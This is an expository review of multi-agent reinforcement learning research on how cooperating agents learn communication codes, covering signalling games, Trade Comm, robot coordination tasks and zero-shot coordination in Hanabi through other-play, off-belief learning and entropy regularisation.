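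In the climbing version, this sender and a Q-learning receiver reached the best code in about 300 episodes. Bhatt and Buro then generated 1,000 games with three states and 1,000 with 32 states, all with random payoffs. The new method found an optimal policy in nearly all runs, more reliably than the alternatives, which included hysteretic and lenient learning. Those two methods may do worse because the message never affects the payoff. A sender can get the same reward from several messages and keep switching among them, which makes it hard for the receiver to learn what each message means.

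This change is modest compared with CAPI. Each player still learns separately, and neither needs to know the payoffs or the other's policy. But the sender no longer has to discover that distinct messages are useful, because the designer has built that in. This helps only when information is worth sending and the messages themselves don't affect the payoff. In game A of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, a player 1 that always tried to reveal its card would score 2 instead of 2.25. If there were fewer messages than states, the sender would also have to decide which states should share a message. The right choice depends on the payoffs, which the rule doesn't use.

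Bhatt and Buro also tested an approximate version of their new sender in a grid game called Treasure Hunt. One player can easily see where the treasure is but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but may have to search several tunnels. The best score without communication is 13. Ordinary training beat that score in 5 of 12 runs, and the new sender beat it in 11 of 12. An earlier method, which adds a training bonus for informative messages, beat it in all 12 runs and averaged 16.45, compared with 14.29 for the new sender.

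### Later results on the same games

Researchers still use these games, mostly in smaller versions or for other purposes. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (Heymann and Lanctot, 2024) lets players see hidden information during training and penalises them for relying on it. The idea comes from teaching a child a card game with the cards face up. The method builds on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method from computer poker that shifts each decision towards the options that would have done better.

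The test of Trade Comm used only two or three items or messages. Over 100 runs, progressive hiding reached the best score faster and more often than the same learner without the extra information. On Tiny Bridge, its best result was 20.76, roughly two-thirds of the way from the no-coordination score to the optimum. It needed only 75 episodes, but these too are hard to compare with episodes of ordinary play, because the algorithm as written calculates expected rewards for every situation a player could face.

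Heymann and Lanctot also designed a signalling game with a safe option. Alice knows whether the state is "same" or "different" and chooses heads or tails. Bob sees her choice but not the state, and can answer heads, answer tails or pass. Early in training, passing is the better choice for Bob, and once he always passes, neither player learns anything more. Game E has the same kind of trap. A standard form of CFR never reached the target score in 1,000 attempts, while progressive hiding, which shows the players more during training, reached it 48% of the time.

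Some results look stronger than they are. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) came very close to the best score on three small Tiny Hanabi games, but its games A, B and C are not the suite's games of the same names. It also tested Trade Comm with two items, mainly measuring distance from a Nash equilibrium. That distance can be zero even when the score is zero, because if both players always offer an item they don't have, no trade succeeds and neither player can change that alone. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021), which also tested Trade Comm, notes that the game has many equilibria when the players have explored only some of their possible policies.

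Language models can now attempt these games without practice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the rules of game E and had each write a program for both players. The best code is to play C with the first card and A with the second. Some programs instead followed alphabetical order, playing A with the first card and C with the second. Under the suite's payoffs, that code is worth at most 7.5, less than always playing safe. Programs written separately often used different codes. In a modified game where both codes work equally well, nearly all programs used the alphabetical one and scored almost perfectly.

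No one appears to have published a rerun of 12-item Trade Comm with current learning methods. The zeros in Sokota and colleagues' comparison come from five methods tested at the start of the decade, and newer methods may do better. The benchmark has also become an easier test of decentralised control in general, because a system that can read the rules could write the obvious numbered code for both players. The game is still hard for agents that must find a code from their rewards alone.

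## Experiments that isolate what goes wrong

A low score shows that two learners ended up without a good code, but not where they went wrong. The channel may be too narrow, their networks may be unable to represent a code, they may find a code and then lose it, or they may never find one. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Possible cause | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The channel is too narrow | A code written by hand for the same signals also fails, and adding signals helps |
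| The networks can't represent a code | The same networks fail however one trains them |
| The pair finds a code and loses it | Scores rise and then fall, and a pair that starts with a working code drifts away from it |
| The pair never finds a code | Scores stay near those of a silent pair, but if one player is already competent, the other learns its part |

In the smallest games, we can check directly that the channel has enough capacity and that a table of values can represent a perfect code. Checking the equivalent for neural networks that process images or control robots requires an experiment.

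### Passing errors back through the channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of training the same kind of network. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent chooses its messages by Q-learning, as it chooses any other action, and learns only from rewards. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), messages are continuous numbers during training, so the algorithm can calculate how the receiver's error would change if a message were slightly higher or lower and adjust the sender's network accordingly. After training, the system rounds each number to 0 or 1, so both methods end up with the same narrow channel.

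An example in the paper's appendix shows why this helps. The sender and the receiver each see a private digit, 0 or 1. The receiver then picks one of two actions. The right action, which depends on whether the digits match, pays 1, and the wrong one pays −1. While the receiver ignores the messages, every message has an average reward of 0, so a RIAL sender has nothing to learn from.

A DIAL sender does have something to learn from. Suppose the receiver's estimate of an action's value rises slightly with the message, as is likely with random starting weights. If the action is right, the estimate was too low, and a higher message would have reduced the error. If the action is wrong, a lower message would have reduced it. Given the receiver's digit, each action is right for one of the sender's digits and wrong for the other, so the corrections push the messages for 0 and 1 apart and a code begins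 to form.

This works only because the sender's update uses the receiver's weights, private digit and error. During training, the two networks are effectively one network with a noisy link in the middle. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) object in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that such methods model several agents as a single entity. DIAL is a reasonable way to compute a joint policy, but it doesn't show that separate learners can develop a code.

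One of the 2016 tests was a riddle in which a warden sends a randomly chosen prisoner into a room with a light switch each day. The prisoner can flip the switch or announce that everyone has now visited the room. The team scores 1 if the announcement is true and −1 if it is false. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, whether or not the agents shared a network. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. The fourth prisoner also makes the game longer, which raises the number of possible policies per prisoner from 4¹⁰⁹² to 4⁸⁸⁵⁷².

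In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had four one-bit messages to describe it. DIAL pairs learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL pairs failed to learn the task. Both methods used the same network design, and four bits are enough to distinguish ten digits, so RIAL's failure came from the way it learned.

### Signals that the receiver ignores

Researchers can easily mistake an informative sender for a working code. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on payoff tables that changed every round. Both agents saw the full table, exchanged messages that carried no payoff penalty, and then acted. Each agent had its own payoffs, so these were not common-payoff games, but the same mistake is possible there too.

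When each agent had four actions, its messages seemed to indicate its next action. The mutual information between the two was 0.51, compared with 0.008 for random messages. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages were still about as informative, at 0.49, even though the other agent never saw them. Even with the channel intact, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 98% of games.

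The informative signals were a by-product of the network design. Each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its message and its action. Those layers had learned to separate situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained message output reflected some of that separation. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for messages, the mutual information fell to 0.12.

Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when messages depend on what the sender sees or intends, and positive listening when messages change what the receiver does. Researchers can test for listening by changing a message and checking whether the receiver acts differently. Switching the channel off after training is a less reliable test, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages carried no useful information. Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of agents trained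 with a channel to pairs trained without one.

### Helping one player at a time

Eccles and colleagues described the difficulty as a joint exploration problem and tested that diagnosis directly. They gave each player a reason to do its part before the other did, by adding a term to what it minimises during training. The speaker's term is

(H(m | x) − H_target)² − λ H(m)

Here m is the message, x is everything the speaker has seen and done so far, λ is a weight, and H is entropy, a measure of randomness. The speaker does well on this term if it uses all its messages about equally often overall but chooses less randomly in any particular situation, which requires sending different messages in different situations. The target is typically half the maximum entropy, because maximising the information in the messages led to poor solutions.

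The listener's term is

−Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

where π(a | x) is the probability that the listener takes action a, π̄(a | x′) is an estimate of that probability with the messages removed, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose a listener with two actions would pick each half the time without messages, but picks one of them 90% of the time after a certain message. The sum is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For a listener that ignores messages, it is 0.

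Neither term depends on whether the players understand each other. In the Lewis game, players using opposite codes would satisfy both terms as well as players sharing a perfect code, and still score 0. The terms only get the players to use the channel, so that the ordinary reward can improve the code.

Eccles and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages. The listener sees another digit and must name the sum. Without communication, the pair is right one time in ten. The other task is Treasure Hunt, the grid game that Bhatt and Buro also used. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the pair did clearly better than it could without communicating.

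| Extra training term | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The digit task provides the most direct evidence for the diagnosis. At intervals during training, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much the listener could gain by making the best use of the speaker's current messages, and how much the speaker could gain by choosing the best messages for the current listener. Without the listening or signalling term, both possible gains stayed low throughout, so neither player had much to learn from. With the listening term, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed, whereas the listener's rose first with the signalling term. These results match the prediction from the payoff formula for the Lewis game.

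Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't work in any of the 50 runs with digits. A speaker can't influence a listener that ignores it, and the most influential message might be the same whatever the speaker sees.

The extra terms didn't guarantee a good code either. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the player that could see the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel, leaving its partner to search the others. The partner did respond to the messages, though. When Eccles and colleagues replaced them with a constant signal for the rightmost tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101.

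Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* and removed reward from the sender's training. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and sent the compressed version as the message. The sender learned from the reconstruction error, so its messages were informative whether or not the receiver used them. The receiver learned from rewards how to act on the messages.

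In one of their tasks, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. The average reward, out of 1, was 0.98 with the autoencoder and 0.73 with Eccles and colleagues' signalling and listening terms. It was 0.17 when the agents learned their messages from reward alone, and 0.12 when they could not communicate.

Lin and colleagues then added a second network that took the autoencoder's output and learned from reward which message to send. Scores fell on two of their three tasks, and longer training didn't help. The added network had to discover which messages were useful, so it brought back the original search problem rather than causing the pair to lose a code it had already found.

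Autoencoders are also limited because they describe whatever the sender sees, including details the receiver doesn't need. If the channel can't carry everything, the system still needs a way to choose what to leave out.

### Two senders with the same four signals

Lin and colleagues also found some evidence against the idea that the channel is too narrow. They let agents send each other the full contents of a hidden layer, a far larger message. These agents scored 0.91 on the door task, no better than agents using the autoencoder's short messages.

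Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, found that giving a learned sender more symbols didn't help. They suggest that a larger message space makes it harder for the agents to converge on a code. In their main comparison, a designed message did far better than a learned one. But Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, point out that the learned sender had one bit per step, while the designed message was a list of continuous numbers. This difference in capacity could explain the gap.

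Chauhan and Bera compared scripted and learned senders, each with four signals, or 2 bits, per decision. In every task, one simulated robot sees a hidden variable with four equally likely values, and the other needs to know it. The scripted sender names the hidden value, and the receiver learns to respond. The learned sender and its receiver have to develop a code together. Chauhan and Bera trained the pairs for 15 million steps with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and repeated each condition with 25 random seeds.

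The three tasks differ in how strongly the robots affect each other physically. In the uncoupled task, a flying observer sees which of four sectors contains the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. In the partly coupled task, two arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them can see. The other arm receives no readings of the bar's position or of its partner's hand, so it can't just follow its partner's movements. In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles.

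| Task | Exact information | Scripted sender, 2 bits | Learned sender, 2 bits | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partly coupled | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigidly coupled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The humanoids don't need messages in the rigid task, because each can feel where the other is going. Chauhan and Bera say that earlier work on robot control has mostly studied this kind of tight coupling, by dividing one robot's joints among several agents. If a learned code adds nothing under such coupling, that isn't evidence that learning failed.

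The zero success rate under silence in the uncoupled task is also misleading, because the silent vehicle learns to stand still rather than choose where to go. The fairer baseline is a scripted vehicle that picks one sector and drives there without any message, which succeeds 24% of the time.

The two senders differ on the partly coupled task. The scripted sender's success rate was 0.374 higher than the learned sender's with the same four signals, so 2 bits were clearly enough. The learned sender's success rate was only 0.068 higher than that of the silent runs, well within the noise (p = 0.40). The averages also hide that the learned runs and the silent runs each split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Some pairs evidently manage the task without messages, so one good run doesn't prove that a pair has a code.

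### Starting from a trained receiver

To find out why the learned sender fell short, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the final networks of the scripted runs. The receiver had already learned to act on a four-signal code, but the sender had never chosen a message. This setup is close to the one in Calvano and colleagues' theory, where the receiver doesn't have to learn.

The learned sender's success rate rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The scripted sender was still ahead by 0.079, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Chauhan and Bera conclude that the initial search fails, because the network can represent a good code and training doesn't destroy it.

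The size of this improvement is hard to interpret because the new runs inherited both arms' motor skills as well as the receiver's understanding of the signals. They also had 15 million training steps on top of the 15 million used to train the inherited networks. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that both advantages inflate the difference. Separating the effects would take at least two more controls: a pair trained from scratch for 30 million steps, and a pair that inherits motor skills but whose receiver has not been trained on signals.

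They also argue that their case against the other explanations doesn't depend on these advantages. That seems right for representation, because the same kind of network with the same four signals learned a working code from scratch on the uncoupled task.

Their argument that pairs don't lose codes they have found is weaker. A code that is stable with a skilled receiver may still be lost while the receiver is learning to move its arm. Silent pairs sometimes succeed, so the inherited skills and extra practice might have raised the score without help from messages. Repeating Lowe and colleagues' scrambling test on these pairs would show how much they relied on the channel.

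The results for other learners on the partly coupled task complicate the picture further:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scripted sender | 0.936 |
| Learned sender, starting from a trained receiver | 0.857 |
| RIAL | 0.691 |
| Learned sender, from scratch | 0.562 |
| Learned sender with a centralised critic (11 seeds) | 0.531 |
| Silence | 0.494 |
| ST-DRU, a variant of DIAL | 0.486 |

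RIAL beat silence by 0.196 (p = 0.013), so learning from reward did produce some useful communication. Chauhan and Bera's evidence supports the claim that the learners they tested find a good code much less reliably than a designer can supply one. It does not support their stronger claim that reinforcement learning cannot discover the protocol in this task.

RIAL's result is also surprising because DIAL did better in the 2016 experiments. Chauhan and Bera's learned channel is a form of DIAL that rounds each message to one of four codes. Passing errors back from the receiver wasn't enough to make that channel work on this task, and RIAL, which doesn't pass errors back, did better.

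On the uncoupled task, every learning method in the comparison scored at least 0.93, so learners can sometimes overcome the difficulty of joint exploration even when both players start from scratch. The difference is probably due to how well a pair can do without a code. Two silent arms succeed about half the time, while a vehicle without messages succeeds at most about a quarter of the time. The arms are more like the players in game E, where the reward for the safe action is high enough to discourage signalling.

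Chauhan and Bera tested the signalling and listening terms and the autoencoder only on the uncoupled task, where the plain channel already worked. Both scored slightly lower than that channel. The partly coupled task would be a much better test because learners need help there.

### How long the learners had

All of these results depend on how long training runs. Chauhan and Bera report that their learned channel used only one of its signals until about 2 million steps, and that a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. An experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that the pair couldn't learn a code.

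This matters for a recent negative result in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026), which tested five policy-gradient variants on a standard speaker-listener task. The speaker knows which landmark is the goal but can't move, and the listener has to go there. One variant was ordinary independent PPO, and the other four added corrections for how an agent's current behaviour affects its own later learning, its partner's later learning, or both.

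In Stag Hunt, players can coordinate on a safe outcome or a better one. Correcting for the partner's learning raised the share of starting points that led to the better outcome from 27.0% to 42.6%. The correction made no difference on the speaker-listener task, where all 25 runs of all five variants missed the success threshold of −10. The variants' average returns ranged from −25.9 to −25.6, and the best single run reached −21.6.

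Each run had only 750,000 steps, a twentieth of the number Chauhan and Bera used. The tasks differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but the result can't show that these methods would never learn the task. The comparison also had no silent baseline, so the returns alone aren't enough to tell whether the pairs had no code, had part of a code, or had trouble moving to the right place.

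On a related task in the same study, 16 to 18 of 25 runs passed, depending on the variant. But the threshold for that task was −22, and average returns were only slightly better than on the speaker-listener task. Much of the difference in pass rates may therefore come from the choice of thresholds.

### Codes that only one partner can read

Even the successful codes worked poorly between robots from different runs. Chauhan and Bera took the pairs that had learned the uncoupled task and swapped partners between runs, testing all 600 combinations. The robots' success rate fell from 0.980 with their own partners to 0.144 with the new ones, which is worse than the scripted vehicle that ignores messages.

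A single translation table would fix the problem for swapped Trade Comm teams, but here the best translation Chauhan and Bera found for each pair of runs recovered only 17% of the lost performance on average. A shuffled version of the translation recovered 9%, so some of the 17% may not have come from real translation.

Part of the reason may be that the signals carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle should steer, in roughly equal measure. The same signal could therefore mean different things at different points in a journey. Chauhan and Bera's theory predicts that a separate translation for each context would make optimal codes mutually readable, but their attempt at this did slightly worse than a single translation. Most journeys ended early, leaving an average of about nine steps of data for one of the four contexts and two for another,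 far too few to work out what four signals meant.

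## Hanabi and the test of an unfamiliar partner

Chauhan and Bera's robots could rarely work with partners from other training runs. Researchers often study the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game far larger than Trade Comm. Hanabi is also a problem for the explanations given so far, because the kind of learner that fails at Trade Comm plays Hanabi almost perfectly.

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card they place scores a point, so the top score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint, and regains one by discarding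 a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card, and it scores 0 if it loses all three.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 27 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out a single red card for no other obvious reason, that card is probably safe to play.

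### Why one hint is hard to judge alone

Bard and colleagues argue that the value of a hint depends on the whole code. Suppose two players give colour hints only for playable cards, in four equally common situations, so the receiver plays any card hinted by colour. If one player then gives a colour hint in a fifth, equally common situation, to warn against discarding a valuable card that can't be played yet, the receiver plays the card and the team loses a life.

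The trial loses a life, so the warning looks like a mistake, although it might be useful if the receiver expected it. But if the receiver expected it, a card hinted by colour would be playable only 80% of the time, and the four old uses of the hint would be less useful. A learner that tries one action at a time measures only the lost life. Bard and colleagues identify this flaw in two common exploration methods, epsilon-greedy choice and bonuses for random behaviour.

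Their experiments seemed to support this. In 50 separate two-player runs of an actor-critic learner, about a third of the pairs scored below 15 and appeared to have stopped improving. With three or more players, hand-coded bots outscored every learner tested.

### Independent learners do well anyway

Later that year, Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported that independent Q-learning averaged 23.77 in two-player games over 13 runs. They had included it only as a baseline for SAD, their method for removing exploration noise from signals. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, raised the figure for independent Q-learning to 24.23. Independent PPO reached 24.51 in Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant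 Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. The table also draws on a survey of records by Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, a form of Q-learning (2019) | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Actor-critic (2019) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Best hand-coded bots (2019) | 22.99 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
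| Independent Q-learning (2019) | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| SAD (2019) | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Best with search (to early 2022) | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |
| Independent PPO (2025) | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |

The 2019 scores are from the learners' best runs, while the independent PPO scores are averages over four or five runs. BAD, the coordinator method for large games, scored 23.92 with two players, slightly less than the best independent Q-learning run. The Ataraxos system has since set new records for every number of players. Nobody can average 25, because some shuffles make a perfect game impossible.

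Bard and colleagues identify changes that independent learners can't evaluate properly. But these learners can evidently build a very good code without making those changes, so the argument doesn't show that they must do badly.

### What search adds

SPARTA is a search method that improves a finished policy, called the blueprint, during play. All players agree on the blueprint beforehand. On its turn, the searching player samples hands it might be holding, given what it has seen. It tries each of about 20 actions in simulated games where everyone then follows the blueprint. If one action beats the blueprint's choice by a set margin, the player takes it. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) credits the self-play record at the time to SPARTA with SAD's policy as the blueprint.

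SPARTA looks only one move ahead, so it can't find two changes that improve the score only when made together. Sokota and colleagues note that it fails even in some small games. Fickinger and colleagues' RL search retrains the policy network during the game, for the next few moves only. In one version, it changes both players' behaviour together, using only information both can see. The researchers ran this joint search once and gave both players the result, though each player could in principle have run it independently. The joint search took 180 seconds per move to look two moves ahead, compared with 4 seconds for SPARTA's single-player search.

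RL search raised the independently trained policy's score from 24.23 to 24.62, closing about half the gap to a perfect 25. With the usual eight hint tokens, the search methods scored almost the same. When Fickinger and colleagues reduced the maximum number of tokens to two, searching for joint changes did much better than SPARTA. The learners' codes can therefore still be improved by changes that both players must make together, and these changes matter more when hints are scarce.

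### Why Hanabi may be easier to learn than Trade Comm

Hanabi's size is a poor guide to how hard it is for learners. Finding a winning sequence of plays in a generalised form of the game is NP-complete even for one player who can see every card, yet learners do well at the ordinary game.

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers define success. An average Hanabi score of 23.77 is 95% of the maximum, but those independent Q-learners played a perfect game only 44% of the time. In 12-item Trade Comm, Sokota and colleagues counted even a pair that scored 92% of the maximum as a failure. Some of their independent Q-learners might look quite successful by Hanabi's standards.

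Hu and Foerster's agents also trained for 72 hours on billions of samples, while the neural networks that scored 0.12 in 10-item Trade Comm trained for only 5 million steps. That gap alone could explain much of the difference in performance, but the games also differ in ways that should affect learning.

Hanabi rewards each successful play, while Trade Comm gives no reward unless both players get everything right. Before the players share any code, progress in communicating in one direction raises the Trade Comm score by only a twelfth as much as it would in a one-way game. If Trade Comm gave half a point for each correctly identified item, the same progress would raise the score six times as much. Training the same learners on both versions would directly test whether the all-or-nothing reward makes the game harder to learn.

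Grooten and colleagues' experiment fits the idea that small successes guide learning, but it doesn't settle the matter. Their agents lost all their lives at first and scored 0, but the number of cards they played successfully quickly rose to just above five, because any 1 can start a stack. They learned to play higher cards and keep a life only later. However, the players in this simplified game could see their own cards, so they didn't need a code, and the researchers added extra rewards for playing cards.

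Hints in Hanabi have built-in meaning because the rules guarantee that they are true. A receiver can therefore learn to use hints even if its partner gives them at random, and the partner then has a reason to choose them well. This removes much of the joint exploration problem, since one player can start learning without the other. In Trade Comm, by contrast, utterances mean nothing until the players have a code. Off-belief learning, described below, starts from the literal meaning of hints, so its success is indirect evidence for this explanation.

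A Hanabi pair can improve gradually because one convention can help even while the rest of its code is poor. Rainbow agents, for example, typically used number hints to mark the newest card as playable. But gradual improvement can't be the whole explanation, because Trade Comm codes can also improve one distinction at a time, and a third of Bard and colleagues' actor-critic runs got stuck despite the many small steps available.

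Hu and Foerster's "independent" players shared one network, which by Amato's definition makes their training centralised. What the network learns in one seat is available in the other, and the players need only one code for both directions. Giving each player its own network would show how much sharing helps.

Hu and Foerster tested the effect of exploration noise. SAD scored only 0.04 points higher than otherwise similar agents with two players, but 0.88 points higher with five. They also tried SAD on a small game like game E. Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5 out of 10 over 100 runs, and adding SAD's extra signal raised this to 9.97. If every failed run settled for the safe score of 8, about a quarter of the independent runs failed, so an average this high can include a substantial number of pairs that never found the code.

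Built-in meaning is probably the most important difference between the games, because it lets learning start on one side. It also matters when players meet a partner they have never trained with.

### Equally good codes that do not fit together

Bard and colleagues paired ten of their best two-player actor-critic agents with one another. Each scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but some scored almost nothing with any other agent. The agents had learned different conventions. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

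A game with two signals shows why this happens. In a version used by Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and can turn a light on or leave it off. Bob sees the light and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, and either player can stop the game for 1 point.

"On means cat" and "on means dog" are both perfect codes worth 10. Nothing in the rules favours either one, so chance early in training determines which code a run learns. If Alice and Bob come from runs that learned different codes, Bob always guesses wrong and they score −10. If half the runs learn each code, the average score over random pairings is 0. They would do better if Alice always showed Bob the animal instead of signalling, which scores 7 with any partner who follows the same plan.

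So a team that trains together should use the light and score 10, but players who meet for the first time should give up points for certainty. Researchers call the problem of playing well with an unfamiliar partner zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree on a general training method in advance, but their agents can't practise together.

### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed training agents so that they can't rely on arbitrary labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In each training game, the program applies a randomly chosen symmetry to each player's policy. The agents then maximise

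expected reward = average over φ₁ and φ₂ of u(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the symmetries and u is the ordinary expected reward. In the cat-and-dog game, this reverses the two players' codes relative to each other half the time. Either code then averages 0, while showing the animal still earns 7, so the agents learn to show it.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. A code in which red means "play your first card" and blue means "play your second" fails when the two colours are swapped. Relabelling the colours does not affect number hints, so agents can still build conventions on them.

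Two codes may use number hints in incompatible ways without being relabellings of each other, and other-play has no way to choose between them. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, found that other-play agents from the original research still scored lower with one another than with copies of themselves. They suspect that some training runs had not made full use of the symmetries. Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance.

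Hu, Lerer and colleagues tried several other approaches to Hanabi, including training in a population and k-level reasoning, where each new agent learns the best reply to the one before. None produced high cross-play scores. But Forkel and colleagues list a later version of k-level reasoning, from Cui, Hu and colleagues' *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), among the methods that brought large improvements.

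### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents agents from reading arbitrary meanings into past actions. It works in levels:

1. Start with a fixed policy that acts at random.
2. Train a new policy that interprets everything its partner has done so far as if the fixed policy had chosen it, but expects future actions to follow the new policy.
3. Make the new policy the fixed one and repeat.

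At the first level, the agent assumes that its partner acts at random, so a Hanabi hint conveys only its literal content. The agent learns to play sensibly on that basis. At the next level, it can infer more from a hint because it assumes that a sensible player gave it. The conventions develop from the rules of the game, so separate training runs tend to reach the same ones.

In the cat-and-dog game, Bob learns nothing from a light that Alice might have switched at random. Guessing would score 0 on average, so he stops the game for 1 point. Alice then prefers to show him the animal and score 7. In Trade Comm the method would never get started, because an utterance chosen at random carries no information about the speaker's item and the rules allow no other way to reveal it.

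Off-belief learning sacrifices some useful flexibility. Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random will also ignore a convention the two have just established during the game.

The original version, trained for four levels, scored 24.10 in two-player self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues later trained their own version for six levels, and it scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

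### Making ordinary learners more random

Forkel and colleagues then found that ordinary independent PPO could do at least as well if they changed one setting. PPO normally includes a small bonus, weighted by α, for randomness in the agent's choices (entropy). They trained agents with a much larger α than usual and, after training, had them always take the action with the highest probability under their policy.

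| Method | 2 players, self-play | 2 players, cross-play | 3 players, self-play | 3 players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| Off-belief learning, original | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |
| Off-belief learning, Forkel and colleagues | 24.35 | 24.30 | 24.48 | 24.47 |
| Independent PPO, α = 0.05 | 24.49 | 24.46 | 24.66 | 24.55 |

(The last row is for a network that processes public and private information separately. A more standard network gave similar results.)

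The effect was even larger with more players. With the smaller entropy bonus, agents in four- and five-player games scored about 0.3 in cross-play, although they scored more than 24 with their own partners. With the larger bonus, cross-play scores rose to 24.30 with four players and 23.59 with five. Bard and colleagues had listed entropy bonuses among the exploration methods that lead agents to misjudge hints, yet a larger bonus solved most of the cross-play problem in their benchmark.

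Forkel and colleagues also proved that, for agents that store a separate probability for every action in every situation, learning has only one resting point above some value of α. This point is the same wherever learning starts, so separate runs agree, and the policy there respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers smooth learning with exact averages. An earlier version of the paper also covered learning from random samples, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it.

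Agreement doesn't guarantee a useful code, as the two-state Lewis game shows. At a resting point, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values divided by α. As before, let x and y be the chances that the sender uses signal 1 in the two states, and u and v the chances that the receiver answers the two signals with act 1. Then

x − y = tanh((u − v)/2α) and u − v = tanh((x − y)/2α)

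The function tanh moves any nonzero input closer to zero. If α is at least 1/2, each difference would have to be smaller in size than the other, which is impossible unless both are 0. Babbling is therefore the only resting point, and separate runs match only because none of them has a code.

The method can also make players too cautious. If showing the animal loses 8 points instead of 3, it is still the best plan for strangers, with a score of 2. But at the settings where separate runs agree, Bob guesses too randomly for Alice to risk the loss, so she stops the game for 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only by using so much randomness that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

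Hanabi avoids this trade-off, probably because its hints have literal meanings. Players can communicate a great deal without choosing among equivalent codes, so a policy that respects every symmetry can still score more than 24.

### How unfamiliar are the partners?

Most cross-play tests use agents that differ only in the random numbers used during training. Agents written by separate teams might differ in many other ways. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested other-play in Yokai with 22 implementations, which varied in details such as the type of network and how the step size changed. They trained eight agents with each implementation and discarded 11 implementations that did poorly even in self-play.

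Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for separate runs of the same implementation. The difference is well within the margin of error, which supports the usual test. But one team wrote all the implementations. They also all used the same basic learning method, so the experiment provides little evidence about partners trained by a different one.

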